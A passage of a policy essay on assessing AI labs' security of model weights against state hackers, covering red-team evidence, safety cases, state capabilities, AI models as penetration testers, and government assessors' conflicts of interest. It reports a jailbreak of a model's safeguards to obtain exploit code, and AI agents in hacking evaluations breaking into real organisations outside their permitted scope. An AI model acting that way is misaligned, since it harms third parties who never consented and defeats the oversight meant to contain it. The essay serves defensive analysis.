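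Another possible measure is how much work attackers need to get in. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes measuring this work in person-days or money, and warns that the result depends on which red team does the test. A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time taken to crack a password was not a useful measure, because an adversary willing to spend months or years doesn't care whether cracking it takes hours or days.

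The amount of effort behind a test is most informative when attackers succeed with very little. GAO found that a two-person team had taken full control of one weapon system in a day, which is enough to rule out any claim that the system could withstand a state. If the attackers fail, their effort is much weaker evidence, because a state could put in far more. Five testers working for three months put in 1.25 person-years, while RAND's standard state operation (OC4) has about 100 people for a year, or 80 times as much labour.

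Some testing guides promise more than this. *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (2020) criticises one that offers to measure what it calls "Actual Security". A lab that reports such a score should also say who did the testing, what they could try and how long they had.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Companies already write them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A lab could write one for the claim that a named state has less than a 5 per cent chance of copying its weights over the network in the next year. Part of it might look like this:

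| Step in the argument | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All copies of the weights are in enclaves | Searches and access records | A researcher makes a new copy |
| Data can leave the enclave's network only slowly | Design review and measured transfer rates | The limiting hardware contains a hidden flaw |
| Defenders would notice before a transfer finished | Planted intrusions | The intruder can silence the monitoring |

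Suppose the evidence suggests that a state has a 20 per cent chance of getting into an enclave during the year, and tests with planted intrusions suggest a 10 per cent chance that the defenders would then miss the transfer. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 2 per cent risk of theft by this route, which is well below the limit. Reaching this estimate does not require 59 failed attacks.

But the 10 per cent comes from intrusions that the lab's own testers planted. A state skilled enough to enter the enclave may also know how to silence the monitoring, in which case the risk is closer to 20 per cent. The safety case doesn't settle whether a state could do this, but the assessor can use it to identify which assumption to check with someone who knows state methods.

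A safety case can also become a way to defend a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years.

One way to avoid this is to look for evidence against the argument. Böhme recommends that engineers who find a flaw correct both the system and the security method that failed to prevent it. For example, if a red team finds a copy of the weights outside the enclaves, the lab should delete it and find out why its searches missed it.

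### How long a result stays valid

*Towards a Science of Trust* (2015) argues that every security claim, like a cryptographic key, has a lifetime. A lab's security can change whenever engineers add a cluster, install new software or give another team access to the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit of an AI company may become misleading within days or weeks.

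A test result can also become outdated even if the lab changes nothing. Spectre defeated seL4's guarantee without any change to seL4's code. More ordinary flaws cause the same problem much more often, and DOT&E reported that attackers could turn most newly discovered vulnerabilities into working attacks within 30 days.

Confidence can fall quickly after a test. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that some change gives a state a way into a lab that could previously keep it out. If nobody checks again, the 91 per cent confidence from the state-level test falls to about 49 per cent after a year, slightly below its level before the test. The monthly figure is invented, but a lab that relies on last year's test implicitly assumes that the real figure is low.

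Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine periodic in-depth reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after major changes. A new data centre or a new copy of the weights could trigger a check at a lab, and so could intelligence that a state had acquired a new attack method. The lab can watch for most of these changes itself, but it may never hear about the new attack method unless a government tells it.

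A lab's test results can improve over several years without the lab gaining on its adversaries. MeriTalk, a trade news outlet, reported on an earlier DOT&E assessment in which red teams were having more trouble getting into military systems. The office still estimated that defences were not improving faster than foreign attackers' abilities.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even with a perfect estimate of the chance of theft, a lab would still have to decide whether its security was adequate. Suppose everyone agreed that a state had a 9 per cent chance of stealing a model's weights this year. A company might accept that for a model about to become obsolete, but the same chance would be much more serious for a model that could help design biological weapons. Hacking experience helps people estimate the chance of theft, but not decide whether to accept it.

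At least on paper, the Pentagon treats assessing a system's controls and authorising the system as separate steps, according to GAO. A red team that declares a lab "secure enough" has done both, and readers may not notice that it chose the standard for "enough" as well as measuring the lab's security.

Leaving the choice to the lab creates a different problem, because the lab doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion and other people $10 billion, and a $150 million project would cut the chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent. The project would save the company an expected $100 million, which is less than it costs, but the expected saving for everyone combined would be $600 million. These figures are invented too, but the gap between private and public losses is real. RAND warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences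 far beyond its own company.

A public body could set the limit instead, after hearing from the lab, security experts and people who would suffer from a theft. Regulators have stated such limits as numbers before. In 1988 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that no large industrial plant should expose any member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, and invited comments. RAND defines its security levels with words such as "likely" instead, so two assessors could agree on the chance of a theft and still disagree about whether a lab had reached SL4.

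## What state operators add to private testers and AI systems

The earlier calculations assumed that a state-level team was more than twice as likely as a private team to break into a vulnerable lab. The real difference depends on what state operators have that private testers lack, and on how much of it they could use against a lab that had invited them to test it.

### Stocks of zero-days

States hold zero-days. RAND cites reports that the NSA found EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows file-sharing, years before anyone outside the agency knew of the flaw. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four zero-days. China also gets zero-days through a law that requires people who find a vulnerability there to tell the state before telling the company whose product is affected.

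Private groups can find and use zero-days too. RAND puts their market price at $10,000 to $2.5 million each, depending on the platform. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, had an exploit that for years let its clients run malware on any iPhone without the owner noticing. But NSO says it sells only to governments, so a lab or its testers may not be able to buy the best exploits even though a market exists.

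The size of a state's stock of zero-days is harder for private testers to match. A group's stock is roughly the number it finds each year multiplied by the number of years each one stays secret. RAND cites a median of five years before an outsider finds the same flaw. A service that found ten a year, each lasting five years, would hold about 50. An equally skilled private team hired for three months might find two. RAND points out that monitoring software and a few layers of defence can stop an attacker with two zero-days but may fail against one with 50.

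An invited agency would probably withhold most of its stock of zero-day exploits, for the reasons given earlier, but it might not need them. Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit and later contributed to the SL5 draft, told a security conference in January 2016 that state hackers get into most large networks through persistence, without a zero-day.

### Implants and suppliers

An implant is hardware or software that an attacker hides in a target's equipment. According to documents that RAND cites, American agencies planned in 2011 to place millions of them. States have also taken over suppliers. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the machines it sold. Harris and Harris worry that a state could use AI suppliers in the same way, because American data centres depend on Chinese factories for important components.

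Private testers have caught up with state operators on small devices. In a leaked NSA catalogue that *Der Spiegel* published in 2013, a USB plug with a hidden radio cost about $20,000. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable, sold openly, that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Private testers can't buy a chip maker or alter its designs, and an American agency could not lawfully do that to a supplier for a test either. The lab can still test its own inspections by slipping a modified server into a delivery and seeing whether anyone notices. Experience with real implants would help make the modification realistic.

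### People and buildings

In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car containing Wi-Fi interception equipment beside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Some private testers also park outside offices with an antenna.

States also recruit employees to pass them information. American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with passing users' private data to Saudi Arabia, and a jury convicted one of them in 2022. Harris and Harris write that many researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese state presses people with family or money in China, including American citizens, to become sources. This doesn't show that any particular researcher is a source.

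A lab can test how its staff respond to an approach without blackmailing anyone. RAND includes occasional tests of employees' integrity among its SL4 measures. A tester might pose as a headhunter and offer a researcher a large fee to "consult" on an unreleased model, then see whether the researcher reports the approach. A former intelligence officer would probably write a better script than a software engineer, but the test requires no government power.

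### Leaked signals

Governments knew about attacks that recover data from a machine's stray signals some 40 years before most outsiders took them seriously. During the Second World War, an engineer at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope across the room jumped whenever a military cipher machine was running. In a demonstration, the company recovered about three-quarters of the messages from a building 80 feet away. In 1985, a Dutch engineer, Wim van Eck, showed publicly that cheap equipment could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio signals.

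Universities now openly study how to recover secrets from the signals that computers leak. In 2013, Israeli researchers recovered a 4,096-bit encryption key from the faint sounds a laptop made while using it. That key is 512 bytes long, and one terabyte of model weights is about two billion times larger. Leaked signals are therefore most useful for stealing something small, such as a conversation or the key to an encrypted weight file that a spy can copy by other means.

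An AI lab can permit these tests on its premises, and a private laboratory can carry them out, but the private laboratory can't know how much better a foreign service's receivers and analysis are than its own.

### Long campaigns and legal authority

American agencies reported in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Private teams rarely get five months, but their contracts set that limit, and a lab could agree to longer ones. If a tester cost $400,000 a year, a lab could employ five of them for five years for $10 million, which is RAND's upper budget for one standard state operation (OC4).

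State operators have also practised against defenders who were really trying to catch them. Getting caught has few consequences for a private tester, but an operator may lose tools and access that took years to build. This probably makes good operators more patient, though nobody has published a comparison.

Long campaigns also raise the possibility that an intruder is already inside. Harris and Harris write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs, and lab insiders told them that states were regularly stealing weights. Their evidence is testimony and a few public cases, which don't let a reader check the claim for any one lab. If the claim is true, the most urgent job is to search for intruders, and RAND's SL3 benchmark requires frequent searches. Private companies can be very good at this. In December 2020, the security company FireEye discovered the SolarWinds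 operation, in which Russian intelligence had entered several US government agencies undetected.

Legal authority is the hardest advantage for private teams to copy, but it would add little to an invited test. Harris and Harris note that the US constitution keeps American agencies from spying on American companies, while China's services have no such limit. An NSA team testing a San Francisco lab could not use the powers that make a Chinese service dangerous to that lab.

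### The case for substitution

Former operators already work for private testing firms. Dave Aitel left the NSA and in 2002 founded Immunity, which sold a kit of working exploits to other testers. David McGuire worked on the NSA's red team before he helped found SpecterOps, the company testing OpenAI's systems by attacking them.

The lab can make up for much of what these people had to leave behind by giving testers what a state would have obtained itself. RAND quotes the vulnerability researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that when an attacker keeps trying, any exposed part of a system is itself the weakness, and finding a particular bug in it is "just a detail". If a state will eventually find a flaw in some server, the lab can give testers control of that server instead of having them search for the flaw. Assumed-breach tests are based on this reasoning, which also applies well beyond software.

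| What a state might obtain | What the lab can give testers | What this leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| A zero-day in a server | Control of the server | Whether anyone would notice the break-in |
| A recruited engineer | The engineer's account and badge | Whether vetting or colleagues would expose a real recruit |
| An encryption key read from leaked signals | The key | Whether the shielding works |
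| Years of studying the network | Diagrams and source code on the first day | Whether defenders would find a long-term intruder |

At Security Level 3 (SL3), RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the lab's designs and code, and expanded access to its systems. It calls for experience dealing with intelligence agencies only at SL4.

The method also works on several defences at once. RAND wants four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may have many zero-days and other capabilities years ahead of public knowledge. Testers can switch off one layer, or several, and see whether the remaining ones hold. If some layers fail and at least one survives, the number of combinations to test is

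*2^k − 2*

where *k* is the number of layers. Four layers give 14 combinations, which a patient team could work through. Eight give 254, so the testers would have to choose, and a former operator's sense of which defences tend to fail together would be valuable.

The layers also have to be independent. As a made-up example, if a state had a 50 per cent chance of holding a working exploit for each of four layers, and the chances were unrelated, it could get through all four about 6 per cent of the time. If all four ran on the same operating system, one exploit might get through every layer, and the figure could be close to 50 per cent. Checking for shared software requires no secret knowledge.

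### Where substitution stops

A lab can give testers an account without knowing how a state would steal it, but not a position that it doesn't know an attacker could reach. Before the public knew that equipment leaks signals, a careful tester might have assumed that a spy had the guard's keys, the clerk's password and a copy of the wiring plan. She would not have thought of a receiver in the building across the street, and no password or key could have simulated the access it gave.

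A secret exploit for a familiar server therefore matters less than it seems, because its effect is known and a lab can give private testers the same access. A secret new route of attack is more dangerous. If nobody outside government knows the technique, nobody outside government can give testers its effect. A private team's failure is then no evidence that the lab is secure against it, however many layers of defense the lab switched off for the test.

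Outsiders sometimes work out what states are doing. In 2008, academics used a weakness in MD5, an algorithm for checking that data is genuine, to create a false certificate authority, the kind of body that vouches for websites. Four years later, investigators found that a long-running espionage operation had exploited MD5 to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. The academics had identified the danger correctly, but the operation used a variant of the attack that cryptographers had not seen before, so a tester who had only the published version would have been using a slightly different attack.

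Operation Triangulation gives some idea of the delay. The attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a Russian security company whose business is finding such attacks. Private experts later reconstructed the method in detail, but Kaspersky did not detect the spying until 2023, and the earliest traces it found dated from 2019.

Nobody outside government can say how many secret attack routes exist today. States may have fewer than they used to, because public security research is far larger than it was in 1943 or even 1985, but the people who could confirm this have good reason not to. The problem doesn't matter for a lab that only has to withstand criminals. It does matter for a lab that claims to withstand OC5 operations, because private testing can't cover these routes, however much of it the lab does.

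### Private assessors

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is one of the best-known private companies in AI security. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report with five others, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The company has also published a paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, which means running a model on hardware that uses encryption to hide the weights and users' data from the machine's operator.

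This is good evidence that Irregular understands how to defend weights. It is weaker evidence that the company could imitate a state attacking them, because much of its public work with OpenAI and Anthropic has measured how well their models can hack. Irregular's page on the RAND report doesn't describe its staff's backgrounds. A lab or regulator thinking of hiring the company should ask how many of its staff have run operations for a government, how recently, and whether those people would be assigned to the project.

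The same questions apply to any firm that advertises "nation-state experience". The phrase could describe a team of recent operators, a company with one founder who left an agency 15 years ago, or people who spent their government careers defending networks, which is useful experience but different from attacking them.

### AI systems as testers

In 2026, AI models became good enough at hacking to change what a private team can do. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The programme gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

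According to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, about 200 participating organisations found over 10,000 high or critical flaws. One of the model's early finds was a 27-year-old flaw in the security-minded operating system OpenBSD, and nobody can tell whether an intelligence service already knew about it.

Results like these weaken the argument based on states' stocks of zero-days in two ways. A private team with such a model can find more flaws in a three-month test. And if vendors use the same models to find and repair flaws, a state's zero-days should stop working sooner. If the average zero-day lasted one year instead of five, an intelligence service that found ten a year would hold about ten instead of 50. But the service can also use AI, and may find new zero-days faster.

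Finding a flaw is only one step in an intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all of them in three of ten runs in April, and a later version of the model did so in six of ten in May. With so few runs, the true success rate could have been from about 7 to 65 per cent in April and 26 to 88 per cent in May, so part of the improvement may be luck.

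Even at the lower success rate of 30 per cent, ten independent attempts would give a 97 per cent chance of at least one complete attack. Failed attempts on a range use only computing time, but in a live network each one may set off an alarm. A range result also doesn't show whether the model could stay hidden for five months, as CISA's team did in SILENTSHIELD.

Showing that an adversary's chance of success is below 5 per cent takes 59 failed attacks. A model could make that many attempts on a copy of a lab's network in days, but the bound would apply only to an attacker with the same abilities, and repeated runs of one model will tend to miss the same things. Using several models from different companies would help a little, but they learned mostly from public material, so they may share its gaps.

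On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* describes that level as the ability to find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. If OpenAI's rating of its own model is accurate, a private tester with full access to Astra would have a capability that only a few states had before.

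Few testers will have full access, because OpenAI restricts the strongest hacking abilities to a small group and the public version refuses advanced requests. An assessor who reports that "an AI red team failed to get in" should say which version the team used, because a model that refuses half the steps tests little of the lab's security.

Government hackers can also lose access to AI models. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for everyone. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government's own hackers were affected too. Earlier that month, Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* report based on anonymous sources, wrote that about six Anthropic engineers were working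 at the NSA to help it use Mythos. The NSA evidently thought a private company's model would help even its expert hackers.

More than 100 security specialists and executives asked the administration to withdraw the order. They wrote that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. If they are right, losing one model would not severely weaken a private assessor, but attackers would also have similar help.

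### What Mythos did to classified systems

At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Rudd was not at the hearing to confirm this. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses from an industry association and three policy organisations, and none from the NSA, Cyber Command or Anthropic. Warner was repeating a private conversation to support an argument. In a longer version of his remarks in Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, an unofficial newsletter, he says that voluntary testing isn't enough because the next company to build such a tool may be less ethical.

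Warner had made a milder claim in April. In Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’*, he spoke of Mythos's "ability" to break into almost any of the country's most secure systems. By June, he was saying that Mythos had done so.

According to Tom's Hardware, *The Economist* quoted the June version on the 14th, and about a week later it spread on social media as news that an AI had hacked the NSA. The article's author, Shashank Joshi, then warned readers not to take the quotation literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that he thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

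The best account of the test is the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An anonymous US official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run the test together as part of Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

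The two statements agree that the work took hours but differ on what the testers achieved in that time. An attacker has to find a weakness, turn it into a working exploit, and then use the exploit to reach something valuable. The official confirmed only the first step, while Warner's words suggest that the testers completed all three. Both accounts may be accurate if the exploits took longer, or Warner may have misunderstood what Rudd told him. The official's account is more cautious and more specific, so it is safer to rely on, although the official is anonymous and may have had reasons to play the story down.

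Several details needed to settle the matter are missing. Straight Arrow writes that the NSA reportedly used Mythos against its own classified networks, while Virtual Uncle infers that the targets were replicas. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so the testers must have started with some form of access, but nobody has said what it was. There is also no public list of the systems that "almost all" refers to, and no indication of whether the NSA already knew about some of the weaknesses.

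The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether state operators can be replaced. The testers apparently included intelligence personnel, who may have chosen the targets, supplied the access and judged which findings mattered. A private company with the same model might have done less well. But if the weaknesses were new to the NSA, people with the best state expertise had missed flaws that a commercial AI model found in an afternoon. That would count against the strong claim that only state agencies can find the weaknesses that matter.

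The test also had nothing to do with any lab's defences, including those around the weights of Mythos itself.

### What AI systems do not test

An AI model works through a network connection, so for 15 of the 38 attack methods on RAND's list, or about 40 per cent, it can help plan a test but can't carry out most of it. Seven of these methods involve gaining physical access to a building or machine, and five involve recruiting, pressuring or planting people. The other three, such as eavesdropping and reading leaked signals, usually need equipment near the target.

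These are also the areas where RAND's experts disagreed most, so better evidence is most needed there. A model can write a convincing email to a lab's receptionist or imitate a voice on the phone, but it can't follow an engineer through a door, notice that a guard never checks badges after midnight, or open a server to compare its circuit board with the design. A lab that replaced its human testers with AI would learn much more about its software but might stop finding weaknesses in its physical security.

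The same limit applies to research secrets that people carry in their heads. Nobody has shown that a model's success on a network range predicts whether the model could win a researcher's trust over several months.

### Agents that left their permitted scope

AI testers can also attack systems outside the test, as several evaluations showed in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of real organisations. Private contractors ran some of the evaluations. In Anthropic's cases, mistakes in setting up the tests were part of the cause.

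These evaluations did not assess any lab's security, but an AI agent used to test a lab would have the same abilities and might reach the systems of suppliers and customers who have not agreed to an attack. A human tester who reaches a supplier's login page knows that going further may be a crime, whereas an agent told to reach the model weights may go through the supplier's systems to get there, as a state would.

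A written instruction to stay within scope is therefore not enough. The lab also needs to block every network connection that the test doesn't require and have a person approve any move onto a new system. Someone who isn't running the test should be able to cut the agent off. The agent should have no access to the real weights, because sending them to an outside server would be an actual theft, and sending a dummy file is enough to show that the theft is possible.

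These limits make the agent a worse imitation of a state attacker. Testers could let it work freely in an isolated copy of the lab's network, then have people try its successful routes on the live network. The copy will not include laptops and open folders that the lab has forgotten about, so human testers would still have to look for those.

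## Objections to relying on government personnel

A government team may find weaknesses that private testers and AI systems miss, but the team's agency has jobs besides protecting the lab. It may want to keep the flaws it finds for its own use, and its parent department may buy the lab's models or regulate them. The agency may also lose the findings, or have nobody free to do the work.

### Agencies that attack as well as defend

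An NSA team testing a lab might find a zero-day in server software that both the lab and a Chinese ministry use. If the NSA told the vendor, the fix would protect both. If it kept the flaw secret, it could spy on the ministry, but the lab would stay exposed to anyone else who found the flaw.

The US government makes these choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several departments decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own operations. According to Inside Privacy, the White House published the rules in November 2017 after allegations that attackers had exploited flaws the government was withholding. The NSA, which benefits from keeping flaws secret, administers the process as its secretariat.

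The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. Ten of them were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the government had presumably kept those for a while. The appendix doesn't give the number withheld, so the disclosure rate is unknown. The government disclosed 75 per cent of the flaws it considered if it kept 13, but 10 per cent if it kept 351. The agencies don't record how many of the disclosed flaws vendors repaired.

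Some flaws never enter the process. When the rules came out, Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Dark Reading he was worried about an exception for flaws obtained under non-disclosure agreements, which are reportedly common in the trade.

An agency trying to protect a lab has no reason to hide a weakness that is useful only against that lab, such as a forgotten copy of the weights. The conflict arises with flaws in widely used products, such as operating systems and chip software, which the agency may want to keep secret. A contract could require the testers to report every flaw they use, but they could avoid using one that the agency already knew about and wanted to keep secret.

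The lab couldn't tell this silence from a real failure to break in. In the earlier example, a state-level team broke into 90 per cent of vulnerable labs, and a failed attack raised confidence in a lab's security from 50 to 91 per cent. If the agency concealed a third of its break-ins, the team would report success at only 60 per cent of vulnerable labs, and a reported failure would raise confidence to only 71 per cent.

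AI may reduce governments' incentive to keep flaws secret. Che argues in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* that bugs governments used to hoard are becoming available to any educated user of AI. A flaw that others will soon find is worth less to a spy and more dangerous to leave unpatched. Daniel (2026) calls for changes to the equities process for this reason in *After the Flood*.

The government now has a clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, for security flaws found with AI. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the Pentagon's name since 2025) run it together to get flaws repaired faster. But the Department of War includes the NSA and US Cyber Command, so a department that exploits flaws also helps manage reports meant for defenders.

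### The random-number generator with a possible back door

An agency can also give advice that weakens security. In 2006, NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for making encryption keys. The NSA had promoted the method.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can add together and multiply by whole numbers. At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It takes its output from the point *sQ* and its next secret number from the point *sP*. Now suppose somebody knows a number *e* for which

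*P = eQ*

That person can multiply the output point by *e*. Since *e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP*, the result gives the generator's next secret number and every output after it. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

Working out *e* from *P* and *Q* is practically impossible, but whoever chose the points could have picked *e* first. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness deliberately. NIST withdrew its support only after those reports. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

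Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew *e*, but another attacker later exploited the same design. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised changes in its firewall code, and researchers worked out that someone had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different point. Whoever chose the new point could probably decrypt customers' traffic.

The NSA's advice on IBM's cipher tables in the 1970s made that cipher stronger, so a lab has no good reason to reject everything an agency recommends. Accepting advice to add a defence usually carries little risk. But if the agency supplies a component, or tells the lab that an existing defence is unnecessary, the lab should have outside experts check. Those experts need to see the design. Shumow and Ferguson could spot the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator backed by the NSA, because its design was public.

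The agency may also want the lab's models. The NSA was using Mythos in June 2026, and an agency that relies on a model might assess the company that makes it leniently, or try to keep access it gained during a test. There is no public evidence that either has happened. If the test uses a dummy weight file, testers don't need to be given the real weights.

The lab could avoid much of this conflict by choosing an agency that doesn't spy. CISA's job is defence, and its red team stayed hidden for five months in the SILENTSHIELD assessment. But CISA depends on other agencies for much of what it knows about foreign intelligence services.

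### When the assessor's department quarrels with the lab

The NSA belongs to the Department of War, and CAISI, which tests AI models, belongs to the Department of Commerce. In 2026 both departments took action against Anthropic. These actions show that an assessor's department can also act against a lab as its customer or regulator, though neither action concerned how well Anthropic protects its weights.

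The first dispute began over a contract in which the Pentagon wanted to use AI models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In February, after Anthropic refused the terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. In March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let him bar its products from defence contracts.

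The department argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department also cited Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would break the company's terms of use. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Anthropic sued, calling the designation part of an "unlawful campaign of retaliation".

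On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under one of the laws and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her writing that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate". The Pentagon's Emil Michael then said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

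On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, with one of three judges dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for it. The results differ partly because the laws differ in scope. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law in the California case covers risks from an "adversary", while the other covers risks from "any person". The dissenting judge thought both required malicious intent.

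The courts also disagreed about the department's motive. The appeals court found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls this inconsistent with the California findings. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The appeals court's reasoning might lead labs to show government testers less. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A good security assessment looks for this kind of ability. If NSA testers reported that a few employees could secretly change a model before delivery, the department could cite the report as another reason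 to exclude the company.

### The June restriction

In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic released them. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The administration feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

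The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the danger was small, because several less capable models found the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

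A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". Outsiders disagreed about the motive for the order. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or just extremely hawkish about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon.

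It is unclear from the public record whether either action was a punishment. But the government didn't need a security assessment to take either of them, so turning away government testers would not have protected Anthropic. An assessment would, however, have given officials a detailed account of the company's weaknesses. Government testers can also help a lab. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, even though CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls.

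Clear legal limits on how officials may use an assessor's findings would answer part of the objection. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI want a codified process for reviewing new models instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

Until then, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a lab is cooperating voluntarily or under pressure. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. The company says this builds on nearly two years of joint work. Bove points out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which a public dispute with the administration could have disrupted.

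### Findings that others cannot check

If testers explain how they broke in, the lab can repeat the attack to confirm the finding. The lab has no such check when an agency says that it passed, or that it has a problem the agency can't discuss.

A lab would have difficulty answering a secret government finding about its network. Anthropic had the same difficulty in June, in a dispute about a model's safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic could make a proper technical reply only once it had reviewed the report behind the order.

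The engineers who would have to repair a weakness may not be allowed to read about it if the findings are classified. The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, and American labs employ many foreigners. Allied governments might receive a classified briefing, but most foreign regulators and customers would have to trust the US government's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

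The government already keeps secret some of its methods for testing models. Semafor reports that the White House does not plan to publish its framework for evaluating models' cybersecurity risks, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes the benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 as classified. Critics point out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. Semafor's columnist replies that the government has little to hide yet, and that it would want to keep some of what it learns private anyway, because it could help the government's own hackers and defenders.

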